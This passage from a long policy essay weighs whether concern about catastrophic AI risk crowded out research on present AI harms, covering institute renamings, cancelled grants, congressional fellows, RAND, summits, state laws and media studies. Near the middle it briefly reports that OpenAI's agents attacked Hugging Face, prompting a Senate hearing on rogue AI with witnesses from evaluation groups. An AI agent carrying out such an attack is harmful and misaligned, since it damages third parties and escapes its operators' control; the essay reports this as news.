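A company can have good reasons to break up a central team in either field. Colleagues may file warnings with a central team and forget them, and an expert who sits with the engineers may catch a problem sooner. One of TechTarget's analysts said much the same about Meta's ethicists. But an expert who reports to a product's manager has less freedom to delay the product. We can't tell from the stated reasons which effect matters more, and a company would be unlikely to announce that it had closed a team for slowing it down. The Microsoft recording and the refused requests at OpenAI are better evidence, and both point to commercial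 pressure.

These closures don't show whether total staff fell, because a company can break up a famous team and still employ more people on the same subject than before. Displacement could also happen through hiring, if a company that might have hired five ethicists hired ten safety researchers instead. Detecting that would require counts of both kinds of staff over several years, which companies generally don't publish.

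### Britain's AI institute

The British government's first large sum for AI safety research came from a budget for building AI. In April 2023, ministers announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, on top of £900 million for computing. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* presented the money mainly as a way to develop the country's capability in systems like ChatGPT faster. Two months later, its *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described the taskforce's job as leading AI safety research with the same £100 million, so any money diverted to safety came from industrial policy.

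Harms-focused research also gained public money in the same year. UK Research and Innovation, the state research funder, put £31 million into Responsible AI UK, a programme led from the University of Southampton. Its later projects include work on the risks of predictive tools in policing and on ways for people affected by AI to audit it. The programme received less than a third as much as the taskforce, but it added to the field's income. Both fields therefore seem to have gained money in Britain in 2023, with catastrophic-risk work probably gaining more.

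The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. At the launch, the government said the institute would look at every kind of risk, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI. Harms-focused researchers could reasonably take this as a promise.

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government press release said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) listed the risks it would work on: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

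Kyle said the new name reflected what the staff had "always focussed on", according to the UK Parliament record, and that their work did not centre on deciding what counts as bias. Hogarth, by then the institute's chair, also said it had focused on security from the start (LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, disagreed. He said the government had previously committed to tackling these harms through the AI Security Institute, and that it was unclear whether any plan to do so remained (The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

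Birtwistle is right that the institute committed to studying bias, since the launch announcement included it. Hogarth may still be right about the work, because the institute could have made that promise and then spent nearly all its time testing whether models help people make weapons. If so, the renaming withdrew the promise but ended little actual research on bias, and harms-focused researchers had lost most of what they hoped for before 2025.

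The timing suggests a political motive. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which called for AI to be inclusive and ethical. Donald Trump had returned to office in January, and his officials were hostile to anything that looked like policing speech. Kyle also presented the new name as part of a plan for economic growth. None of this proves that he wanted to please the Trump administration, but he did not argue that work on bias had to be dropped to allow work on extinction.

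The new remit also mixes present and future harms. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, and one of the team's first subjects was AI-made images of child sexual abuse, a present harm. The institute also kept its interest in loss of control, and the minister warned of risks "from the models themselves" in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). Crime and national security gained most from the change, so the AI Now Institute directed its criticism at the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. AI Now said advanced AI systems could threaten national security because attackers can exploit their weaknesses.

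### The American institute and cancelled research grants

The American institute began with much less money. It opened within NIST, the federal standards agency, after Biden's executive order of October 2023, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. So small a budget cannot have displaced much research, though the institute's testing and guidance could still influence what companies treated as a risk.

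The Trump administration rejected the vocabulary of both AI safety and tech ethics. In March 2025, NIST sent new terms to the outside researchers who worked with its AI Safety Institute. It left out "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and asked for work on reducing ideological bias. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

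The centre kept a role in testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. As in Britain, the government kept the catastrophic-risk work closest to national security and dropped work on fairness. Harms-focused research received a smaller share of the government's attention because officials objected to fairness research, not because safety researchers had outcompeted it.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the academic research in the US, did more direct damage. In April 2025 it began cancelling grants that no longer matched its priorities, citing research on misinformation and on diversity, equity and inclusion as examples. The Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting body, counted 402 cancelled grants in the first round and claimed savings of $233 million. Later rounds took the number above a thousand. In June a federal judge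 ordered the NSF to restore grants to researchers at the University of California, so not all the losses were permanent.

The grants cancelled in the first round averaged about $580,000 each, but only some of them concerned AI. Many were for science education or for bringing more women and minorities into science, and the total does not separate out studies of biased software. Still, if a tenth of the first-round money had been for harms-focused AI research, the field would have lost about $23 million, nearly three times the $8 million that Humanity AI gave to named projects in its first awards. The savings figure may also be unreliable, because reporters found many errors in that department's accounts.

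The administration chose which grants to cut by their connection with diversity and misinformation, and it cancelled many that had nothing to do with AI. A study of racial bias in hiring software and a programme to recruit Black physics teachers were vulnerable for the same reason. The cuts hit harms-focused research much harder than AI safety, which is consistent with displacement. But the growth of AI safety does not explain the choice of targets, and the cuts would very probably have happened without it.

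### Job losses across American nonprofits

Harms-focused groups also faced a bad year for nonprofits of every kind. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How a Year of Funding Whiplash Reshaped the Nonprofit Work Force* (2026) reports 28,696 nonprofit job cuts in 2025, against 5,640 in the first 11 months of 2024. The count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. The 2025 figure may cover an extra month, but that could hardly explain a fivefold difference.

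The main cause was the loss of federal money. The Center for Neighborhood Technology in Chicago, a healthy organisation until then, lost about $1 million when government agencies cancelled or paused grants and contracts, and it laid off five of its 20 staff. In surveys by the Urban Institute, a research group, the share of nonprofits planning to hire in the coming year fell from 52% at the end of 2024 to 38% in the first half of 2025. The share planning layoffs rose from 3% to 7%, and was 15% among organisations whose funding had been disrupted.

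None of these figures shows how many people who study AI lost their jobs. Official data on nonprofit employment come out only every five years, next in 2029, and are unlikely to identify such a small field. Most of the well-known harms-focused institutes depend more on foundations than on federal grants, so the direct damage to them may have been limited.

The indirect effects could be larger. When federal money disappears, food banks and refugee charities turn to the same foundations that support work on surveillance and discrimination. The International Rescue Committee lost about $400 million from a $1.5 billion budget, and foundations were among the donors that helped. A foundation with many such requests may find it harder to increase a grant to an AI institute, even if it still considers the subject important. Laid-off researchers also faced more competition for jobs, as applications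 on the job board Idealist rose by 75%.

Catastrophic-risk groups were better protected because their largest donors are private and were increasing their grants while federal agencies were cancelling theirs. Harms-focused research would have lost some of its share of funding that year even if no donor had chosen between the two fields.

### Whether a narrow safety agenda made the cuts easier

Critics can accept that politicians and executives made the cuts and still hold the safety movement partly responsible. They argue that people in the movement taught governments to think of AI risk as weapons, hacking and loss of control, so when the political mood changed, officials could drop work on bias and say nothing important had been lost.

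The best evidence for this comes from Britain. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change" even as his department removed bias from the institute's focus. He could say so only if the institute had been doing little on bias. If it had employed, say, 20 people to test models for discrimination, he would have had to dismiss or reassign them. The outcome might have been the same, but the change would have been more visible and probably more controversial.

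The American evidence suggests the opposite. Kamala Harris had defined AI safety broadly in 2023, and NIST had included fairness in the terms it gave its partners. The new administration removed fairness from those terms, along with the word "safety". The cancelled NSF grants had even less to do with any safety agenda, and many had explicit commitments to equity. Under a government that objects to research on discrimination, making that research central to AI safety might have lost safety programmes their funding without saving the research.

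The critics' argument is therefore plausible for Britain and weak for the United States. Even in Britain, it is more about the institute's remit than its budget, since no grant or post is known to have moved from bias to catastrophic risk when the institute changed its name. The institute's staff and their allies outside government may have kept bias a minor part of its work from the beginning. But ministers who wanted a security agency could have done the same on their own, so blaming the safety movement requires evidence that ministers would have chosen differently without its influence.

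## Influence on policymakers

Donors who worry about catastrophic risk gained unusual access to government. By 2023 they were paying the salaries of some congressional staff and giving millions to a think tank that helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. They had also funded some of the people who advised the British government. It is much less clear that harms-focused groups lost influence as a result. The executive order also covered the subjects these groups work on, and both Colorado and the European Union adopted rules against discrimination by AI after the extinction warnings of 2023. Most of the pressure to delay those rules came from business.

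### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the investigation for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer was leading the Senate's work on AI, and his three main allies on it, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one of these fellows. Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI, had one who came straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and for two committees involved in writing AI rules.

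The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs the fellowship, started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received another $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones. A job listing at Rutgers offers fellows one or two years of funding, at $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year. The arrangement is legal under a 1970 law that allows non-profits to pay people who work in government.

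Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Examiner that the arrangement is still a conflict of interest because the fellows may write rules in which their funders have a stake. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and lets their hosts direct all of the fellows' work. Some fellows have published essays arguing against apocalyptic views of AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* presents the programme as a response to a real shortage of expertise, because legislators had already failed to keep up with social media and the gig economy.

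Critics quoted in Politico feared that Horizon fellows would divert Congress from more immediate rules. But the policy most often connected with the fellows is limits on selling advanced chips to China, an issue far removed from facial recognition or automated hiring. Horizon mentions export controls in its profiles of two fellows. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of the best chips, though his office would not say whether the fellow had worked on it.

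An expert who works for free also adds to what an office can do. If a senator's two technology aides had no time for AI, a Horizon fellow might take on export controls without reducing the aides' capacity to work on discrimination. But a fellow who prepares a bill on chips will want the senator to spend hours on it, which could leave the senator less time for discrimination.

Other donors paid for congressional staff too. In September 2023, Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) listed six AI fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, five with senators and one with the Senate Banking Committee. Microsoft and Google were among the companies supporting that programme, according to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, which relays another Politico investigation. Heinrich and Rounds appear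 on both lists. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft also spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022. That is almost six times what Good Ventures gave Horizon the next year, although it covers the companies' lobbying on all subjects, not only AI.

### Witnesses and guests

The Senate's AI Insight Forums, which Schumer organised in late 2023, allow a rough comparison of the two fields' access to policymakers. According to Fortune (2023), the nine sessions had 165 guests, including executives, investors, academics, trade unionists and civil society groups.

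Harms-focused researchers attended the Senate's AI Insight Forums from the start. Deborah Raji, an expert on auditing algorithms, and Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, were at the first session, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum*. The second had 21 guests, and VentureBeat's *Insiders say latest closed-door Senate AI meeting was encouraging* names both Alondra Nelson and the Future of Life Institute's Max Tegmark among them.

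Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* describes the session on national security as perhaps the least balanced. Only three of its 21 guests came from civil society groups or unions, and technology and defence companies dominated the rest. Industry also had most of the seats at the Senate Judiciary hearings of 2023 and 2024, according to Leach.

Nobody seems to have sorted all 165 forum guests by field, so a small imbalance between AI safety and tech ethics could have gone unnoticed. A seat at a forum also gives less access to policymakers than a fellowship. Raji shared an afternoon with the heads of Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, while a Horizon fellow could talk to a senator's staff every day for a year.

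By autumn 2026 the balance of influence had clearly shifted towards catastrophic-risk groups. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI. Three of the five witnesses named by the newsletter thezvi came from the catastrophic-risk field: Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whose organisations test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The newsletter also quotes Nate Soares, MIRI's president, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. He had arranged to meet one representative in Washington, but about six came by with questions.

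The subcommittee had good reason to call these witnesses, because AI agents had carried out an attack and METR had published an investigation on the subject. The invitations would count as displacement if the subcommittee had given up a hearing on discrimination or surveillance to hold this one, but there is no sign that it did.

### RAND and the executive order

Politico's second investigation, in December 2023, concerned the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that advises the American government. Senator Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, repeating its findings that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts of Biden's executive order and had worked particularly on Section 4. This section required developers of the most powerful models to report their training and safety tests to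 the government. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress in September 2023.

RAND played down its part in Biden's executive order. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), a spokesman said RAND had given initial recommendations for some provisions, and that its job was to research important topics and share the results. But the Examiner quotes Matheny telling colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action" due the following week.

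Cruz's letter is partisan, but its figure of $16 million for Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants to RAND is correct. It matches the total of two gifts on the funder's own pages, $5.5 million in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* and $10.5 million in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). Matheny could spend both gifts as he chose, and he put them into training, research funds, RAND's graduate school and a centre for the study of China. Biden signed the executive order on AI in the same month as the larger gift, so that gift can hardly have paid for drafting the order. Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic, though Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

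This network had access to policymakers before ChatGPT was released. Matheny worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and recruited Ben Buchanan from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank he had founded. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan helped design the limits on chip exports. He told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. Buchanan was hired before extinction became a popular subject, so the warnings of 2023 cannot explain his appointment.

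Harms-focused researchers had reason to be pleased with the executive order, which dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. Joy Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Others complained that it would be hard to enforce, or that it concentrated on how people use AI and neglected how companies build it, but neither complaint implies that it ignored present harms.

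The two fields did not get equally strong provisions, though. Section 4 used emergency powers to require companies to report to the government, while much of the rest of the order told federal agencies to write guidance. The emergency powers came from a national defence law, which would have been an awkward basis for rules on hiring software. This weakens the possible criticism that officials less concerned with catastrophe would have used their strongest powers against discrimination. Both fields lost their provisions when Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

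### The British government's advisers

The Citizens, a journalism non-profit, made similar complaints about Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce. Its *Cronyism AI Summit Edition* (2023) called the taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest" and objected to the effective altruists in it. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) published the details. David Krueger, one of two expert researchers on the taskforce's list, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies, presumably for research. Paul Christiano was working at OpenAI and was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI. The government did not answer the newspaper's questions, but the taskforce had said that its appointments would follow the department's normal rules on conflicts of interest.

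The same investigation found at least as many ties to technology companies. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit, had co-founded a company whose investors included two founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal had received $10 million from Google since 2016, about four times the Open Philanthropy grant that Krueger helped it get.

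Company leaders also kept their access to ministers when their message changed. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis briefed Rishi Sunak in 2023 on whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He later presented AI to Keir Starmer's cabinet as a solution to the government's problems, according to the New Statesman (2026). ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), a letter from the committee that vets former ministers' jobs, describes Sunak's application to become a paid senior adviser to Anthropic. His application is weak evidence about why he took up catastrophic risk two years earlier.

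### Bletchley, Paris and Delhi

The agenda of the Bletchley summit is the best evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, such as misuse and loss of control. The fourth covered a range of subjects, including democracy, human rights, fairness and equality.

*World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (ITPro Today, 2023) reports that Sunak announced the summit in June, when policymakers were in "a state of panic" over the extinction statement. The organisers said they did not mean to play down misinformation, bias or job losses, but thought existing international talks and national governments could deal with those better. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said nobody had done in-depth international work focused only on the most advanced systems.

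AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* rejected her reason, pointing out that many well-resourced organisations already worked on catastrophic risks and that journalists found the subject appealing. More than 100 unions, charities and researchers signed an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity and complaining that the people most affected by AI had little part in it.

The organisers had some reason to focus on risks that cross borders and leave other harms to national governments. An engineered pandemic would spread between countries, whereas a country can ban its own police from using facial recognition without international agreement. There were also other talks, and in September 2024 Britain signed a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights. But this reasoning depends on national governments addressing the harms left to them, and Britain's AI institute later dropped bias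 from its work altogether.

It is also unclear whether harms-focused groups would have fared better otherwise. Without the extinction statement, there might have been no summit, and so no roundtable on fairness. These groups lost out at Bletchley only if Sunak would otherwise have called a different meeting or put the same effort into domestic rules.

Catastrophic risk soon lost its place at the top of the summit agenda. The AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, covered themes including public-interest AI and the future of work. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates there that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, with more emphasis on development and on poorer countries' access to AI. Harms-focused groups got more of their subjects onto the Paris programme, but companies and governments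 also used the summit to announce large investments. After this shift, progress on rules about present harms slowed in Europe and the United States. It should have sped up if catastrophic-risk groups had been the main obstacle to such rules.

### Laws on each kind of harm

Since 2024, rules on present harms have run into more trouble than rules on the most advanced models.

| Measure | Main concern | What happened |
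|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI Act (2024) | Discrimination in hiring, housing, lending and similar decisions | Due in February 2026; legislators first put it off to June 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Rights and safety in areas such as hiring, education and policing | Due in August 2026; the EU moved most duties to December 2027 and others to August 2028 |
| California's SB 7 | Automated discipline and firing | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025; legislators returned to worker protection in 2026 |
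| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Transparency, copyright and, for the most powerful models, large-scale risks | Began to apply in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Catastrophic risk | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Illinois has also worked on a bill about advanced models, SB 315. In California, Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks before he vetoed SB 7, so a trade unionist there could easily conclude that legislators cared more about extinction risk than about workers.

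The timing of these measures does not fit that conclusion so well. Colorado adopted its law in May 2024, a year after the extinction statement. The EU proposed its high-risk rules in 2021, and negotiators kept them in the final Act while adding duties for general-purpose models. The extinction warnings did not stop either measure from passing. Both ran into trouble later, when companies would soon have to comply.

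Businesses led the campaigns for delay in Colorado and the EU, and there is no sign that catastrophic-risk groups asked for either delay. In Colorado, technology companies and other employers complained about the cost, and Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the law with reservations, also wanted changes. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the EU for a two-year pause. The executives wanted the pause to cover the rules for general-purpose models too, but those were due within weeks and took effect on time. The high-risk rules were a year away, and the technical standards companies needed to comply with them were late.

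The laws on advanced models also had fewer opponents because they place lighter requirements on fewer companies. SB 53 mainly requires a handful of large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Colorado's law applies to employers, banks, landlords and hospitals that use AI for important decisions. Newsom objected that SB 7 would burden businesses using even innocuous tools. Ambitious safety bills also did badly. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which was much tougher than SB 53, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's governor narrowed the RAISE Act after technology companies lobbied against it.

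Companies are trying to get Congress to override state laws of both kinds. Shaw's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026) reports that an industry non-profit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies that want this. Some of the aides worked for the leaders of the House Democrats' AI task force. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) describes how a group whose members include lobbyists for OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for trips to San Francisco, Los Angeles and London.

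Congress has also paid attention to present harms. Between June and November 2023, its members introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, privacy, deepfakes and election interference, among other subjects. Most did not pass, but in May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent. Unlike the Colorado law, it had support from both parties and from large technology companies.

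### The campaign against effective altruism

Republicans and their allies began attacking effective altruists in government well before Trump's return. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) reports that in December 2023 the House Science Committee questioned whether NIST was relying on weak research from groups like RAND. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) accused Open Philanthropy's grantees of building a pipeline into the administration for people like Christiano. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* suggests that more liberal outlets were suspicious too.

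The attacks became much fiercer in 2025 and 2026. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher rules. A White House memo accused the effective altruism movement of preferring "shrimp over families", referring to its animal welfare work. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quotes a reply from Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. He said that people misunderstand the movement's ideas and that for many years it has given much more to global health than to AI.

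His point matters for the largest sums being cited. The Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* describes a network of donors who have spent $5.9 billion and promised another $37.8 billion. The combined $43 billion is useless as a measure of the safety lobby's budget. The report attributes $3.9 billion in grants to Coefficient Giving, but Coefficient also funds malaria prevention, scientific research and farm animal welfare. Its AI safety grants up to the end of 2025 come to roughly $850 million, around a fifth of the $3.9 billion. The network also includes Reid Hoffman, who helped pay for the 2017 AI ethics fund.

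The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, claims that effective altruists planned the whole campaign for a slowdown that followed the Hugging Face attack. Some of the links it reports are real. For instance, Coefficient funds Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack. But much of the evidence is old forum accounts, shared flats and former relationships, which show only that people in a small field know each other. The Review also notes that the Wall Street Journal published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation. That suggests he arranged his publicity in advance, as people who resign in protest often do.

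The White House attacks the movement in memos, so the movement does not control the executive branch. It can still have influence elsewhere, and its opponents would probably have ignored it if it had none. According to The Stanford Review, 27 members of Congress reposted Coxon's announcement.

The campaign has not helped harms-focused groups, because its leaders oppose them too. In a 2024 letter, Cruz attacked RAND for its research on misinformation as well as its work on AI safety. To show how widely the Biden administration defined "safety", he cited Chen's essay, which had criticised the government for relying on that word. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination for criticism.

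## Public and press attention

Reading about extinction risk from AI does not seem to make people care less about the harm AI already does. Three large survey experiments found no consistent drop in concern, and between 2022 and late 2024 news stories mentioned discrimination by AI nearly twice as often as existential threats. The case for crowding out is stronger in autumn 2026, when one resignation dominated the news and much of the coverage relied on people from AI companies, but it is unclear whether editors dropped stories about bias or surveillance to make room.

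### Three experiments with headlines

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

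Each experiment had four groups. Three read five headlines with short lead texts about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

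The extinction headlines had these effects on how people rated present harms:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
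| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough that a few would fall below 0.05 by luck, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

Only one of the seven effects is clearly different from zero, and it goes against the critics' view. In February, people who had read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than people who had read nothing did.

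The May result for impact is the exception. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms almost half a point lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The June experiment did not reproduce this drop. It had more participants, and each of them rated every statement instead of one picked at random, so its result deserves more weight. The drop in May was probably due to chance. Still, the paper's title is more definite than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi describe in the text as mixed.

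Reading the extinction headlines raised participants' rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, on the five-point scale. But in every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. They also rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, which is strange if they took the question literally, so the impact scale may be a poor measure.

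These results can't settle what happens when a newspaper runs a story about extinction instead of one about present harms, because the experiments compared people who read headlines with people who had read nothing. Participants also saw five headlines only once, so the experiments can't show the effect of months of coverage.

Participants can also give every risk a high rating, whereas editors, legislators and donors have to choose among them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but they base their conclusion on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the dangers of treating AI as human, similarly counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

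### Searches and followers

Google searches are closer to real behaviour than survey ratings are, because looking up a subject takes time. In late 2023 an AI governance researcher who works closer to the safety side than the ethics side used search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate whether interest in extinction reduced interest in present harms.

Because ChatGPT raised interest in every kind of AI risk, the researcher controls for general interest in AI, then tests whether people searched more or less for algorithmic bias when searches for extinction were unusually common for that level of interest. The result is reliable only if nothing else affected both kinds of search.

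The table gives eight of the 14 topics. Each effect is the change in interest in a topic, in standard deviations, when searches about extinction rise by one standard deviation. An effect of 0.3 is modest and would move a topic from a typical level of interest to about its 62nd percentile. The last column compares the months after the warnings of spring 2023 with the months between ChatGPT's release and those warnings.

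| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in extinction | 95% interval | Overall change after the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| Timnit Gebru | +0.2 | −0.04 to 0.37 | +0.1 |
| AI Now Institute | 0.0 | −0.13 to 0.29 | +0.9 |
| Joy Buolamwini | −0.1 | −0.24 to 0.13 | +0.3 |
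| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |

For ten of the 14 topics, the interval includes zero, so the data fit either a small gain or a small loss. Two of the other four gained attention and two lost it. The researcher concluded that attention to extinction had not so far reduced attention to present harms, with copyright as a possible exception.

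Searches for AI ethics and copyright both rose a good deal after the warnings, although the estimated effect of the warnings on both is negative. If the model is right, searches for AI ethics would have risen slightly more without the interest in extinction. That is crowding out in the strict sense, though on a very small scale. The copyright estimate matters less, since most searches about copyright have nothing to do with AI.

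The two clear gains were for a critic and a campaigning organisation, while the two clear losses were for topics. Public alarm about extinction may lead people to look up those who argue about it without making them more curious about what those people study. Four results are too few to establish this.

The researcher called the model's results weak evidence because other events probably affected both kinds of search. A sound model should also show that interest in extinction raises searches for well-known safety advocates. This one estimates increases of 0.1 to 0.3 for Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but −0.1 for Paul Christiano. Its estimate for Bender is higher than for any of them. That link may be real, because the pause letter cited her paper and she wrote a public reply, but few other ethics researchers were so directly involved.

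Follower counts on Twitter, now X, support the same conclusion. Advocates who focus on present harms seem to have gained followers faster during and after the warnings of spring 2023 than before. Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Bender each saw a sudden increase around that time. This is good evidence that the quarrel did not make the critics less visible. It is weaker evidence about attention to the subjects they work on, since some of the new followers may have been interested in the quarrel itself.

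### News stories by type of risk

Newspapers wrote much more about present harms than about existential risks in the two years after ChatGPT's release. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024 and found 16,312 articles that described a negative effect of AI. Of these, 50.6% mentioned risks to society, mainly economic harm and deception. Privacy came up in 13.6%, discrimination in 13.0% and environmental damage in 1.9%. Existential risks, which included loss of control and AI working against human interests, came up in 7.2%.

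About 1,180 of these articles mentioned existential risk and about 2,120 mentioned discrimination. If all the articles in the first group had been about discrimination instead, coverage of discrimination would have grown by a little over half. That is a rough upper limit on displacement in these articles. The real loss must be much smaller, because some articles mentioned both and editors would have given much of the space to other subjects.

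The counts are imprecise. GPT-4o, a language model, sorted the harms into categories, and it put about 15% of them in a plainly wrong category in a sample that people had also labelled. Paywalls and dead links blocked access to almost three-quarters of the articles the researchers wanted to read. They also counted a front-page story about extinction the same as a passing mention, so the figures measure how often a subject came up, not how prominent it was.

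A high count for discrimination can also mislead because some of the stories counted aren't about what harms-focused researchers study. The same team sorted news from six countries into different categories in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). Among American outlets, those on the right were the most likely to cover discrimination and toxic content, in 36.1% of their articles about AI's harms, against 24.9% for those on the left. But the right-wing outlets' examples included an image generator that drew America's founding fathers as people of colour, and chatbots that supposedly favoured the left. Left-wing outlets covered cases that harms-focused researchers do study, including mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and Porcha Woodruff's arrest.

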